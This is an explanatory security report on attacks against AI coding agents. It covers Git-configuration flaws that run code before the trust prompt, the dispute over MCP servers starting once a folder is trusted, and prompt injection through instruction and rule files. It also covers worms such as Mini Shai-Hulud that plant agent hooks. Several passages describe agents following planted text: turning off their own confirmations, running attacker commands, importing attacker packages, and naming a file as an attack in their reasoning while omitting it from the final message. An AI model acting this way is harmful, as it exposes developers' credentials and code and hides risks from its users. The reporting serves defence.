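All three records give the same delivery condition as Manifold. Researchers reported the last two flaws to OpenAI through Pwn2Own, a contest for demonstrating working attacks on current products. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) dates the report of the hooks flaw to 2 June, three months before OpenAI's record appeared. A separate Zero Day Initiative advisory covers the filter flaw.

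Severity scores don't help much in comparing these flaws. In the records, the file-monitor and hooks flaws each score 7.3 out of 10, and the filter flaw scores 9.8. The higher score is based on an attack that needs no action by the user, but according to OpenAI's description in the same record, the user must open the prepared repository. A very similar file-monitor flaw in goose scored 7.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026).

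Public records offer little sign that attackers have used any of these flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had not put the three Codex flaws on its list of exploited vulnerabilities, and a statistical model that estimates the chance of exploitation in the next month put each below 1%. In late October 2026, the same model gave about 25% for CVE-2025-59536, the flaw that let a project approve its own MCP servers (GCVE). The higher figure is only a prediction, but it is consistent with how the attack is delivered, since cloning the project is enough for this flaw but not for the Codex ones.

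### Which versions have fixes

The table covers the GitSpawn flaws and OpenAI's three Codex records. Manifold last retested the agents on 1 September 2026, so vendors may have since fixed the flaws the table lists as open.

| Agent | First fixed version |
| :- | :- |
| Codex CLI | 0.131.0 |
| Codex Desktop for macOS | 26.519.22136 |
| Codex Desktop for Windows | 26.519.21041 (Microsoft Store package 26.519.2081.0) |
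| goose | 1.44.0 |
| Claude Code, file-monitor flaw | 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, second flaw | Open on 1 September |
| Cursor | Fixed, but without a published version number |
| Hermes Agent | Fixed in code change f6234d0, after version 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | Open on 1 September |
| Grok Build | Open on 1 September |

Hermes Agent was still vulnerable when Manifold retested it. OSV's *CVE-2026-71963* (2026), which appeared two days later, lists a fix. VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* identifies that fix by a code change and gives no release number, so users have to check that their copy includes the change. The advisory also warns that the flaw exposed the API keys in the agent's environment. Anyone who opened a suspicious archive with an affected version should replace those keys as well as update.

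OpenAI advises Codex users not to open archives or copied folders that contain somebody else's Git configuration. Until a fix is available, that advice also applies to the other agents. A fresh clone of the project avoids the problem.

The vendors did not all treat the reports as urgent. According to paddo, Alibaba's security team accepted the report on Qwen Code, while xAI closed the one on Grok Build as a duplicate of an earlier report it had marked "informative", a label for reports that a company does not consider vulnerabilities to fix. Manifold contacted the makers of Hermes Agent six times through five channels without getting an assessment. This looks like the earlier argument about Git's security boundary, with agent makers now in the position that editor makers were in then.

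### Why the fixes did not last

Jeff King warned in 2017 about marking Git's dangerous settings one by one, and the Codex records, which list three such settings in three separate entries, support his warning. NVD's *CVE-2026-49959*, on a web interface for Hermes, names more than one such setting in a single entry. A setting can't be permanently labeled safe or dangerous, because its effect depends on which Git command the harness runs and with which options, as Nizry's failed attempts showed. A programmer can make a harmless setting dangerous by adding an option to an existing command.

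Blocking a known setting works for that setting. The company grith, which sells a security tool for coding agents, tested three arrangements on Git 2.43.0. The helper ran under Git's defaults and also with a protection Git introduced in 2022 for a related problem. It did not run when the caller blanked the file-monitor setting, which grith reports Claude Code now does on every call.

The weakness of this approach, paddo argues, is that it protects only individual calls to Git, so anyone who writes a new feature that uses Git has to know to include the protection. The review command in goose, for example, overrode one Git setting, but that setting only affects how Git prints unusual file names. Every other setting in the repository's configuration stayed in force.

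Paddo prefers the VS Code approach, in which the editor runs no Git commands until the user has trusted the folder. This rule is simpler to state and check, and it doesn't require knowing all of Git's settings. But Anthropic had already made a narrow version of this change in November 2025, delaying only `git status` until the user trusted the folder. Five other Git commands still ran before then, and by June `git status` was running early again. Such a rule has to cover every program and every network request, or it will miss cases like the Yarn version check.

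It also depends on the trust decision being sound, which wasn't the case in the two flaws where the dialog never appeared, and it doesn't protect a user who has already agreed to trust the project. Blanking dangerous settings still helps then, since a developer who trusts a colleague's project may not have meant to run whatever is in its Git configuration. Because the two approaches protect at different moments, a harness has good reason to use both. The file-monitor setting has also been involved in cases where neither would be an obvious precaution. GitLab records a Claude Code flaw, now fixed, in which the setting was part of a sandbox escape through worktrees.

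It isn't clear why the behaviour came back in Claude Code. Anthropic may have undone its earlier change by accident, or a new feature may have made its own call to Git. Paddo read the release notes for 2.0.34, 2.1.196 and every later version and found no mention of Git or the trust dialog. Five of Manifold's eight reports were duplicates, so other people were finding the same flaws independently, and an attacker could presumably have found them too. Nizry started by logging everything the agent does before the user answers, and vendors could reasonably repeat that test on each release.

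## What does a developer agree to by trusting a project?

Few people argued that code should run before the developer answers the trust prompt, and vendors fixed most of the flaws that let it. People disagree much more about what should be allowed after the developer says yes. The harness may then start several programs specified in the project, while the developer may have meant to agree only to something narrower, such as letting the model edit files.

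### Four agents and their prompts

*TrustFall*, a report by Utevsky that the security company Adversa AI published on 7 May 2026, tested this with local MCP servers. It first examined Claude Code 2.1.129, then three other command-line agents: Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In all four, a project could supply a server that started as soon as the developer trusted the folder, even if the model never used the server's tools. The demonstration only opened the computer's calculator, but the server ran outside any sandbox with the developer's full privileges, so it could also have read stored credentials or the source code of other projects.

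In Claude Code, a project's settings can still approve the project's own MCP servers. Since the fix for CVE-2025-59536, these approvals take effect only after the user trusts the folder, as Anthropic's current documentation confirms. If a project includes such approvals, the trust prompt is the only prompt the developer sees.

The table gives the prompts as Utevsky found them in May 2026.

| Agent | Mentions MCP servers? | Lists each server? | Answer selected at first |
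| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

In each case, a developer who presses Enter without reading the prompt has agreed to it. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Adversa's chief technology officer, Alex Polyakov, said that VS Code's agent mode behaves the same way but shows a different approval message.

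Claude Code's trust prompt used to be more informative. Before version 2.1, it warned that a project's MCP file could run code, and it let the developer trust everything, trust the folder but leave its MCP servers off, or refuse. The prompt that Utevsky tested read, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" It mentioned that Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", but did not list what would start.

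Anthropic has since put some of the detail back. According to its documentation, the startup dialog now lists the project's allow rules, which let Claude take certain actions without asking, and any extra directories the project would open to it. Since version 2.1.246, if a user moves a running session into an unfamiliar folder, the prompt also lists hooks and helper commands. The documentation doesn't mention MCP servers in either list. Utevsky had objected to three kinds of project setting, and the startup dialog now covers the allow rules but apparently not the two that approve servers. The other vendors may also have reworded their prompts since May.

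### Consent to the whole configuration

Anthropic's security team reviewed the report and declined it as outside the company's threat model, the set of attacks the product is supposed to stop. According to Utevsky, the team replied that the trust dialog is the security boundary for all project-level configuration, so anyone who accepts it consents to the full configuration, including the file that declares MCP servers and the settings file that approves them. CVE-2025-59536 violated that boundary because the servers started before the user had accepted, whereas starting them after acceptance is the intended behavior.

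Utevsky doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to put the boundary there, but objects that the consent is uninformed because the prompt doesn't indicate that programs will start immediately or that they can reach files outside the project. Utevsky argues that a reasonable person would take "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside it. The word "here" in the prompt probably strengthens that impression, but an MCP server isn't limited to the folder.

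The report also accuses Anthropic of inconsistency. At the time, a project that asked for the mode without permission prompts triggered a second warning, in red, with the exit option preselected, but a project that approved its own MCP servers didn't. Utevsky considers the servers more dangerous because they run whatever program the project names as soon as they start, whereas the mode without prompts has no effect until the model takes an action. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the extra warning on one was defence in depth and didn't imply that the other was missing a boundary. The difference in treatment has since grown, because projects can no longer select the mode without prompts at all but can still approve their own servers once the user trusts the folder.

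Anthropic has a reasonable case, because a trusted project will usually run code sooner or later, when the developer builds or tests it. Stolee made a similar argument about Git in 2022. A single boundary also gives researchers a clear test of what counts as a vulnerability. Utevsky's claim that the settings in question have no legitimate reason to be in a repository seems too strong, since Anthropic advises teams to commit their MCP file so that everyone gets the same tools, and committed approvals serve the same purpose.

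Trusting a project is only partly like building it. Someone who runs a build has had the chance to read the project first. The trust prompt appears when the agent starts, so a developer who wants the agent's help inspecting unfamiliar code has to answer the prompt before getting that help.

Anthropic's Claude Code doesn't treat trust as consent to everything, either. Even in a trusted folder, it refuses project settings that turn on the mode without prompts and nearly all those that redirect usage reporting. Anthropic has evidently decided that some settings are too dangerous to accept even from a project the user trusts. A setting that lets a project approve its own programs seems like another one Claude Code should refuse.

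The positions of the other three vendors are less clear, because *TrustFall* records only Anthropic's answer. It has no answer from the others because Utevsky compared their agents only after Anthropic had replied, and concluded that the behaviour was an industry-wide convention that no single vendor could fix in response to a report.

### What a developer can know at the prompt

The prompt is about where the project came from, which developers often know because it's their own work or their employer's. The source is hardest to judge in situations that suit an attacker. Datadog Security Labs gives the examples of a take-home exercise for a job interview, an open-source project that needs debugging and a sample application from a new vendor. In each, the developer has a good reason to open the project but little basis for judging its author. Even a project from a known author may be unsafe,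 because a colleague may have accepted a stranger's change without looking at the configuration.

Datadog's experiments from August 2026 suggest that reading the configuration before starting the agent could easily fail to protect a cautious developer. Because Codex reviews project hooks separately, the researchers looked for a way to run code at startup without declaring a hook. In Codex itself, they could do this with a project-scoped MCP server.

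In Claude Code, the researchers used one of the project's environment settings to make the agent's automatic Git calls at startup run a program from the repository instead of Git. That program then passed the calls on to the real Git, so the session continued normally. As in Codex, the model was not involved and the researchers did not have to approve a shell command.

Anthropic has since changed part of this behaviour, but only on Windows. Its release note of 9 November 2026 describes a stricter way for Claude Code to find the programs it starts itself, such as Git.

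A developer who searched both test projects for hooks and skills would have found nothing suspicious. Datadog Security Labs provides a text search that covers many more kinds of entry, but warns that even an empty result doesn't prove a project safe. The reviewer has to find every hiding place because an attacker needs only one. Datadog is developing a product that monitors agents for malicious behaviour, so it has a commercial interest in making manual review look hopeless. Its experiments still show that checking only the best-known mechanisms isn't enough.

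Both sides of the dispute can draw on this. If a vendor adds an approval step for hooks, an attacker can use MCP servers or environment settings instead, which is an argument for one boundary around everything, as Anthropic has. But if even a careful reader can't tell what will run, it's hard to call the developer's answer at that boundary informed. Datadog advises treating trust in a project like running its setup script, which is a fair description of what trust currently means in these tools, however the prompt is worded. It also advises opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials.

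### What a longer prompt would change

Utevsky recommends three changes to Claude Code. It should ignore MCP server approvals from any file inside the project folder, which would prevent a project's settings from approving servers on the developer's behalf. It should also show a separate dialog for MCP servers, with refusal as the default, and ask once about each new server. The last two changes add prompts, so their value depends partly on whether people read them.

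SecurityWeek compares the trust prompt to Chrome's security warning, which it claims almost everyone allows. Utevsky writes that developers click through prompts like this dozens of times a week. Neither gives measurements. In the VS Code team's tests, people ignored a small notification, but that design differs from a dialog that blocks all work until the user answers. There is too little evidence to estimate how many developers would stop at a fuller prompt.

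Even people who read it might not learn much, because Gemini CLI lists servers only by name, and the project's author chooses the names. Utevsky points out that a malicious server can easily be given the name of an ordinary code formatter. Showing the command as well would help, but it may only refer to a package or script whose contents are elsewhere. A list is probably most useful when it conflicts with what the developer expected, such as when a short interview exercise needs three servers.

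Longer prompts also have a drawback. If most legitimate projects produced a long list of harmless entries, developers would soon learn to skip it. Anthropic tries to reduce prompt fatigue by letting users and organizations exempt safe commands that they run often, according to its security page.

Changing the choices and the default answer demands less of the reader. Claude Code's old prompt let a developer work on a project with its MCP servers off, without judging whether those servers were safe. If refusal were the default, carelessly pressing Enter would start nothing. The wording might be more helpful as one accurate sentence than as a list: the project can start programs immediately, and they can access whatever the developer's account can access. These are arguments from design, and it would take tests with working developers to show which version they understand.

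### Pipelines without a prompt

Many teams also run coding agents in continuous integration, where a server automatically builds, tests or reviews each pull request (a proposed change to the project). Claude Code usually runs there through an official GitHub Action, a ready-made component for GitHub's automated workflows. There is no terminal to show a trust dialog, so Claude Code runs without one. According to Utevsky, the Action also enables the project's MCP servers automatically. An attacker then needs only the file that declares a server, which an outside contributor can include in a pull request.

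Utevsky tried this on a test repository with a planted secret. Seconds after the workflow started, the runner (the machine doing the job) sent all its environment variables, including the secret, to an address the researchers controlled. On a real runner, these variables might include cloud credentials, deployment keys or a token that can change the repository. The test doesn't show how common such exposure is, because that depends on which secrets each team makes available to jobs that handle outsiders' changes.

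Anthropic's documentation confirms that Claude Code loads a project's MCP servers without asking when someone runs it with the non-interactive `-p` option or through its software development kit (SDK), which is how the Action starts it. In the same kinds of run, however, it skips the allow rules in the project's shared settings unless someone has already trusted that exact folder (Anthropic). If a script tries to start a background session in an untrusted folder, the command stops with an error. Anthropic could in principle apply either of these stricter rules to MCP servers, but doing so would break pipelines that rely on those servers.

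This case is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's position than the interactive one. If accepting the dialog counts as consent, nobody has consented in a run that never shows it. Whoever set up the workflow may have agreed on the team's behalf, but they agreed once, before the pull request existed, and the contributor decided afterwards what it would contain. Either the approval has to come from someone who has seen the change, or the team has to limit the run so that it's acceptable whatever the change contains.

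For the first option, Utevsky recommends running the agent only on code that someone has reviewed, such as the main branch after a merge. Pull requests that change the MCP file should fail an automatic check until a person has looked at them. This is safe but inconvenient, since many teams want the agent to help review changes they haven't accepted yet.

Those teams can instead take the agent's configuration from outside the project. Anthropic documents several options for this, and they differ in how much they exclude:

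- `--setting-sources user` stops Claude Code from reading the project's settings files and its MCP file.
- `--strict-mcp-config` limits the run to MCP servers that the operator supplies. It doesn't deal with hooks or other project settings (Anthropic).
- `--bare` leaves out the project's hooks, skills, plugins and MCP servers, but its environment settings and some helper commands still apply.

Datadog's experiment with environment settings suggests that `--bare` alone is not enough for a stranger's code. Teams that use the official Action should also check that their chosen option takes effect there, because the Action enables project servers automatically.

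Anthropic also lets administrators deploy a fixed set of approved MCP servers or turn MCP off entirely. Utevsky suggests blocking all project servers by leaving a managed list of approved server names empty, but this may not work as intended. Claude Code combines most lists from different settings files, so a project might be able to add names to the empty list, a problem that a fixed set avoids.

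Utevsky advises teams to assume that an attacker can take over any runner that starts an agent on unreviewed code, and to keep production credentials and signing keys away from it. A team that has already run Claude Code on strangers' projects should replace any credentials that were within reach, even if the agent's logs show nothing suspicious, because a server can act before the conversation begins.

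Similarly, most of the cloud sessions Anthropic hosts load project servers without asking, but each session runs in its own virtual machine with limited network access by default. The user's GitHub credentials stay outside the machine, which holds only a short-lived credential for that session (Anthropic). A malicious server could still interfere with the session's work, but there would be much less for it to steal than on a developer's laptop.

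## How can text that an agent reads lead to code execution?

Even if a developer rejects every hook and MCP server in a project, the project's text can still lead the model to run an attacker's command. An instruction file in the project can steer the agent towards a harmful action. Text the agent reads while working can also lead it to change a setting that later runs a command or removes an approval step.

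Both depend on the model treating a stranger's text as an instruction. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, which describes a 2025 security review of Copilot's agent mode, explains why models do this. VS Code labels the system's instructions, the user's request and tool output separately, but the service that receives them combines them into one text, and the model has to determine which parts to follow. During the review, text planted in tool output misled GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, although Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist it.

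### Instruction files that come with the project

An attacker who controls an instruction file has an easier job, because the harness presents the file to the model as guidance to follow. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight coding agents, which it did not name because vendors were still dealing with the researchers' reports. All eight loaded instruction files from the project folder, and seven did so without notifying the user. By combining entry points like this one with weaknesses in the agents' tools and approval checks, the researchers ran commands of their choice in five of the eight without any action by the user.

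An instruction file is less dependable for an attacker than a hook. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) notes that Anthropic describes these files as context, not enforced configuration, so the model may ignore them. Researchers therefore have to measure how often a model follows them.

*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) introduced an early test of this kind, AIShellJack. It contains 314 attacks covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do once they reach a computer. Each trial loaded a poisoned rule file, gave the assistant an ordinary coding task in one of five real codebases and recorded the commands it ran, according to a later summary of the work, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Attack success rates ranged from 41% to 84% across Cursor 1.2.2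 and GitHub Copilot 1.102.

These results are for mid-2025 products with models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they shouldn't be taken as rates for current agents. Two of the observations are more likely to still apply. Limiting the agent's access to the terminal did not stop the attacks, because the agent could put the harmful command into the project's code, where it would run when the developer next ran the program. The agents also adapted. When one found that searching the whole disk for cloud credentials was slow, it narrowed the search to the user's home folder, so the attacker would not have needed to know how the machine's files were organized.

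eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports that Mozilla's 0DIN used Claude Code to demonstrate that even a clean-looking repository can expose an agent to prompt injection. Checking a project for obviously suspicious files may therefore not be enough.

### The Copilot flaw of 2025

Planted text has a more lasting effect if it gets the agent to change a setting. An agent may also loosen its own restrictions without an attacker, but in the 2025 cases an outsider's text prompted the change.

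The reviewer at GitHub found that Copilot's file-editing tool in VS Code wrote each change to disk before asking the user to keep or undo it. Writing first is harmless for most source code, which does nothing until somebody runs it, but VS Code reloads some configuration files as soon as they change. In the reviewer's test, a planted issue on GitHub led the agent to alter the configuration entry that controls how an MCP server starts. VS Code reloaded the entry, and the calculator opened before the reviewer could respond.

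Johann Rehberger found another use for the same weakness. His Embrace The Red blog post *GitHub Copilot* describes how planted text could get the agent to turn off Copilot's confirmations by changing a project setting, which let it run shell commands without asking. Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft, which was already tracking the problem, fixed it in its August updates. At least two other researchers had found it independently.

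The user's review of the edit was the trust decision that failed here, because the setting was already in force when Copilot appeared to offer a choice. According to GitHub, VS Code responded by stopping the agent from editing files outside the workspace, and its developers were adding a mandatory confirmation for edits to sensitive files, such as configuration files.

Papers give different CVE numbers for this flaw. Liu, Zhao and colleagues call it CVE-2025-62222, but the official record that links to Rehberger's post is CVE-2025-53773, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). CVE-2025-62222 belongs to a separate entry, GCVE's *Agentic AI and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). Microsoft reserved that number in October, about two months after it fixed the flaw Rehberger described.

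The correct record lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14.0 up to the fix in 17.14.12, although Rehberger worked in VS Code. A company that searched its machines only for the listed product could have missed its VS Code users. Those users need version 1.105.0 or later anyway, because MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) covers a different flaw in earlier versions.

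### The Cursor flaws of 2025

Cursor's agent needed the user's approval to edit an existing file whose name begins with a dot, but not to create a new one, according to MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the record for CVE-2025-54135. If a project had no MCP file yet, planted text could get the agent to create one, and a command of the attacker's choice could then run without the user's approval. CVE-2025-54130 describes the same gap for editor settings files (MITRE). Cursor 1.3.9 fixed both.

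Aim Security, which reported the MCP flaw on 7 July 2025, described a somewhat different failure. SC Media quotes it as saying that a suggested edit to the MCP file was already on disk and could start a command even if the user rejected the edit. Almost the same thing happened in Copilot. Aim gave the fixed version as 1.3, but the official record lists every version below 1.3.9 as affected, so it is safer to check for 1.3.9.

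CVE-2025-54136, another Cursor flaw, is easy to confuse with these because it has the next number and also involves MCP files. To exploit it, somebody with access to a shared project changes an MCP entry that a colleague has already approved (INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025)). This does not require the model to follow planted text.

Copilot and Cursor both allowed the agent to write to files that control what it may do. Both vendors responded partly by protecting those files from unapproved writes. In August 2025, CISA assessed the main vulnerability records for both products and listed no known exploitation of either.

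### Cuckoo Attack

In the Copilot and Cursor cases, an attentive user might have noticed the agent editing a settings file for no apparent reason. *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) studies a case that is harder to spot because the user has asked for the edit. When a developer asks an agent to install an MCP server by following the instructions in its repository, the agent has to add a configuration entry that starts the server. If someone has tampered with the instructions, that entry can also run other code. The developer sees the agent change the expected file, and the server works.

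The researchers divide the attack into infection, when the agent writes the entry, and persistence, when the editor later runs it during routine work. They tested nine combinations of agent and editor, with models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Qwen3. They planted the entry in all nine, and the command ran in all but Cursor, which they suspected had blocked it with a narrow filter. Microsoft and ByteDance confirmed the problem.

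With automatic approval off, the user had to approve between one and five steps, depending on the product, and most of these were parts of a normal installation. With it on, most of the products required no approval. Requiring approval still gives limited protection, because the user asked for the MCP file to be edited and would have to read the new entry itself to notice anything harmful.

Part of the study was a survey of how far developers let agents do this work:

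| Task | Willing to use an agent, or had already done so |
| :- | :- |
| Set up a development environment from a project's README file | 80% |
| Create or change build configuration | 74% |
| Change editor settings | 73% |

Respondents rated their willingness from 0 to 10, where 10 meant they had already used an agent for the task, so the percentages mix past use with willingness and do not show how often agents edit configuration. The paper also gives the number of respondents as 124 in one place and 112 in another. The results support little more than the conclusion that many developers find the practice acceptable.

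Of 64 respondents who used automatic approval, 49 understood the risks, and 44 of those said they would or might keep using it, so more warnings would probably not change their minds.

### Running tests in a poisoned repository

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks fixed and varied what the user did. They planted harmful code in 20 real repositories and ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on them 1,920 times. They let the agent act without approval and counted an attack as successful if a planted secret reached a test server.

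The user's choice of task affected the success rate most. Attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, compared with 24.9% for preparing the environment, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug.

The harmful code was in a test file for three of these tasks, so its location does not explain the gap between running tests and fixing bugs. An agent fixing a bug reads and changes selected code, and it may never run the poisoned test. The comparison with preparing an environment is harder to interpret because the harmful code there was in a build file. Zhu and colleagues argue that agents inspect build files but treat test files as something to run. When agents had read the poisoned file, they warned the user in 35.7% of runs that prepared an environment and 11.3% of runs that ran tests. This fits their explanation, but the type of file may account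 for some of the difference.

The researchers also tested whether the wording of a request mattered. They collected screenshots of real prompts from social media, kept 635 prompts, and had a language model rewrite the tasks in three of the styles they found. Very short, indirect requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 29% (uncertainty range 2% to 49%). Requests full of typos seemed to make attacks slightly more successful and warnings rarer, but these differences could have been due to chance.

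The paper gives two incompatible explanations for the effect of short requests. According to one passage, the agent explores the project more thoroughly and discovers the poisoned files. According to another, it does less work. The detailed example supports the second explanation, because the agent given a short request ran two test commands instead of six and never reached the poisoned tests. This is not a good reason for developers to write vaguer requests.

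Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. For the warnings to prevent attacks, the harness would have to hold the command until someone had read them.

The order of the tasks was similar in smaller tests with other agents and models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 resisted best, and Codex did worst with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenCode, another coding agent, did better than Codex with the same GPT-5.4 model, which suggests that the harness matters as well as the model. These figures don't apply directly to someone who approves each command.

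### Memory files and insecure code

An attacker might prefer to have the agent write vulnerable code, which could go into a product and be exploited later. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested whether an instruction file, which they call a memory file, could cause this. They wrote moderate and forceful versions of files that presented leaving out defensive checks as normal engineering practice. Claude Code (with Sonnet 5.5) and OpenCode (with Qwen 3.8 27B and with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) then completed 36 tasks from real C and C++ projects, with and without the files.

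The share of secure completions changed by between -8 and +6 percentage points, and it rose in four of the six comparisons. When completions were paired by task, 30 of the 204 pairs had only one secure completion. It came from the run without the file in 15 of those pairs and from the run with the file in the other 15. This is what one would expect if the files had no effect and the agents' code varied from run to run.

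However, the study can't rule out a moderate effect. Each agent attempted each of the 36 tasks once per condition, and the researchers estimate that a difference of fewer than six tasks could be due to chance. A change of up to about 14 percentage points could therefore have gone undetected. The researchers plan to repeat every task at least three times and to add a harmless file for comparison.

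In the same experiment, Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages to the developer, sometimes explaining that it had left out checks because of instructions in the file. The two OpenCode models mentioned it almost only in their reasoning, which a developer may never read. In 18 sessions, the agent identified the file as an attack in its reasoning, but the final message mentioned it in only four. Compared with the run without the file, the code went from secure to insecure in three of these 18 sessions and from insecure to secure in two. An agent can apparently recognise a suspicious file and still write vulnerable code, so the code needs its own security tests.

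### Rule files and the choice of package

The other October 2026 study, *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), got very different results from the same kind of file. The researchers tested whether a poisoned rule file could make an agent import an attacker's chosen package instead of a well-known one. Developers often download rule files shared by others, so an attacker would not need access to the victim's project. The researchers used harmless stand-in packages on a private server and turned off the agents' confirmation steps.

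In the main tests, five open-weight models worked on Python tasks in the OpenHands agent framework. When the injected text had been refined automatically, the agents imported the wrong package in 79.29% of cases on average, and the resulting code ran it in 67.68%. With a hand-written injection, the rates were 14.99% and 11.35%.

Larger models were not immune. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5, using text that the researchers had prepared with a smaller model.

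| Package that the agent should have used | Imported the stand-in | Ran the stand-in |
| :- | :- | :- |
| pandas | 98% | 98% |
| Matplotlib | 94% | 92% |
| seaborn | 81% | 79% |
| SciPy | 66% | 62% |
| NumPy | 39% | 39% |

Across the models in the main tests, more popular packages were harder to replace. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have seen these packages more often in training and are better at using them. This explanation is plausible, but the pattern is based on a handful of packages.

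### Why the results differ

These studies measured different things, so it would be a mistake to average their success rates or pick one as the true rate. Changing a package is a small request that fits the purpose of a rule file, since teams have good reasons to tell an agent which packages to use. The agent can comply and still produce working code. Leaving out safety checks affects many decisions in a program and probably goes against behavior the models learned in training.

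The outcomes also differ in how easy they are to detect. A package name either appears in the code or doesn't. The memory-file study counted a completion as insecure if it failed to compile or if one particular input still triggered the original fault. Agents sometimes write such code without any encouragement, so a small effect could easily go unnoticed.

The attackers also put in unequal effort. A language model drafted the memory files and the researchers revised them by hand, whereas Wang and colleagues refined their text against an agent's responses. Wang and colleagues' hand-written injection did far worse than their refined text, so the weak result for memory files may be a poor guide to what a more persistent attacker could achieve. Nobody has yet tried equally refined text on both goals with the same agents.

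The attacker who put harmful code in the project's tests didn't have to persuade the agent to run them, because the user had asked it to. Training a model to ignore planted instructions should help against a poisoned instruction file, but it would not stop the agent from running those tests. Preventing the harm would require the agent to inspect the test code first or the harness to limit what the tests can reach.

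## How have attackers used these files to stay on developers' machines?

Most of the attacks described so far were tests by researchers, but criminals have used the same files against real developers. A group linked to North Korea put editor tasks into fake job-interview projects. In 2026, several worms (malicious programs that spread by copying themselves) planted agent hooks so their code would run again later.

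### Contagious Interview

Microsoft (2026) dates the Contagious Interview campaign to at least December 2022. The attackers pose as recruiters for cryptocurrency traders or AI companies and run what looks like a normal hiring process, with technical discussions and follow-up messages. As part of the assessment, they ask the candidate to download a project from a hosting service such as GitHub and run it.

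In more recent cases, the candidate only had to open the project in VS Code and accept the trust prompt. A task in the project then downloaded a backdoor, which gave the attackers remote control of the machine. They used it to search for cloud credentials, signing keys, cryptocurrency wallets and password-manager data.

The trust prompt worked as designed, but the attackers had already used the interview to win the candidate's trust. VS Code's newer prompt for automatic tasks gives candidates with an up-to-date copy another chance to refuse. Refusing might not protect them, though, because in February Microsoft described related projects that could also run the attackers' code when someone started the application. Starting the application is hard to avoid in a coding exercise.

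Microsoft's February report does not name a state. Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* attributes the interviews to a "North Korea-aligned" group also known as Famous Chollima. OpenSourceMalware's *DPRK Contagious Interview “Fake Font” Abuses VS Code Tasks* also points to North Korea but calls the group Lazarus Group.

Trend Micro also found that victims were infecting other developers. Some committed the malicious task file along with their own work, so colleagues who cloned the repository received the file. In other cases, the attackers used their remote access to add code to the victim's repositories. In late March 2026, Trend Micro found more than 750 public repositories containing the injected code and 523 malicious task files. These figures don't give the number of victims, because the attackers ran some of the repositories themselves and one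 infected developer could affect several repositories.

The infected repositories included at least five belonging to the database company DataStax and all four belonging to Neutralinojs, an open-source project with about 8,400 stars on GitHub. No one noticed the changes to Neutralinojs for three days. Trend Micro recommends doing interview exercises in a disposable environment. It also recommends that organizations require signed commits and block changes that rewrite a repository's history.

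### Mini Shai-Hulud

A worm can spread without a recruiter persuading anyone. The first Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025 on npm's public registry. According to the security company Akamai, the worm stole a token for publishing packages, found every package the token could change and published infected versions. A group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for a 2026 version, Mini Shai-Hulud.

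VentureBeat reports that on 11 May 2026 the worm published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from the TanStack project within six minutes. Two days later, it had reached 172 packages on npm and PyPI, the Python registry.

A larger wave followed on 19 May, when attackers used a stolen npm account that maintained many of the AntV charting packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits @antv Ecosystem, 639 Compromised npm Package Versions* (2026) counts 323 affected packages. Snyk's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits AntV* (2026) also counts 323, with about 16 million combined downloads a week. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* counts 317. GitHub, which runs npm, removed 640 malicious packages and cancelled 61,274 publishing tokens, according to Microsoft (2026).

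The worm first ran when someone installed an affected package. After collecting credentials, it set up ways to run again. SafeDep found that it added session-start hooks for Claude Code and Codex, and a VS Code task that ran when someone opened the folder. It made these changes on the victim's machine and used stolen GitHub tokens to make them in repositories the victim could edit. It also installed background services, which could run without an editor or agent.

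The security company Tenable reports that the worm searched the whole home folder for agents' settings files and added hooks to them. If the worm changed the user's own settings, the hook would apply in every project, including ones that never contained the infected package. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* calls this the first real supply-chain attack designed to persist through agent sessions.

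SafeDep and Microsoft disagree about which machines the 19 May version could infect. Microsoft writes that the program stopped immediately unless it was running on Linux in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, so it would not have infected developers' laptops. SafeDep describes changes to local agent settings and services on both Linux and macOS. Both companies list the same fingerprint for the malicious file, so they were examining the same version.

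Relying on Microsoft's narrower reading would be risky. In its report, Microsoft itself advises replacing credentials from developer environments as well as build systems. In early June, the security company Deepwatch investigated malware from the same family at a customer where alerts came from many developers' machines. This shows that the family reached more than build servers, though it doesn't establish what the 19 May version did.

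### Miasma

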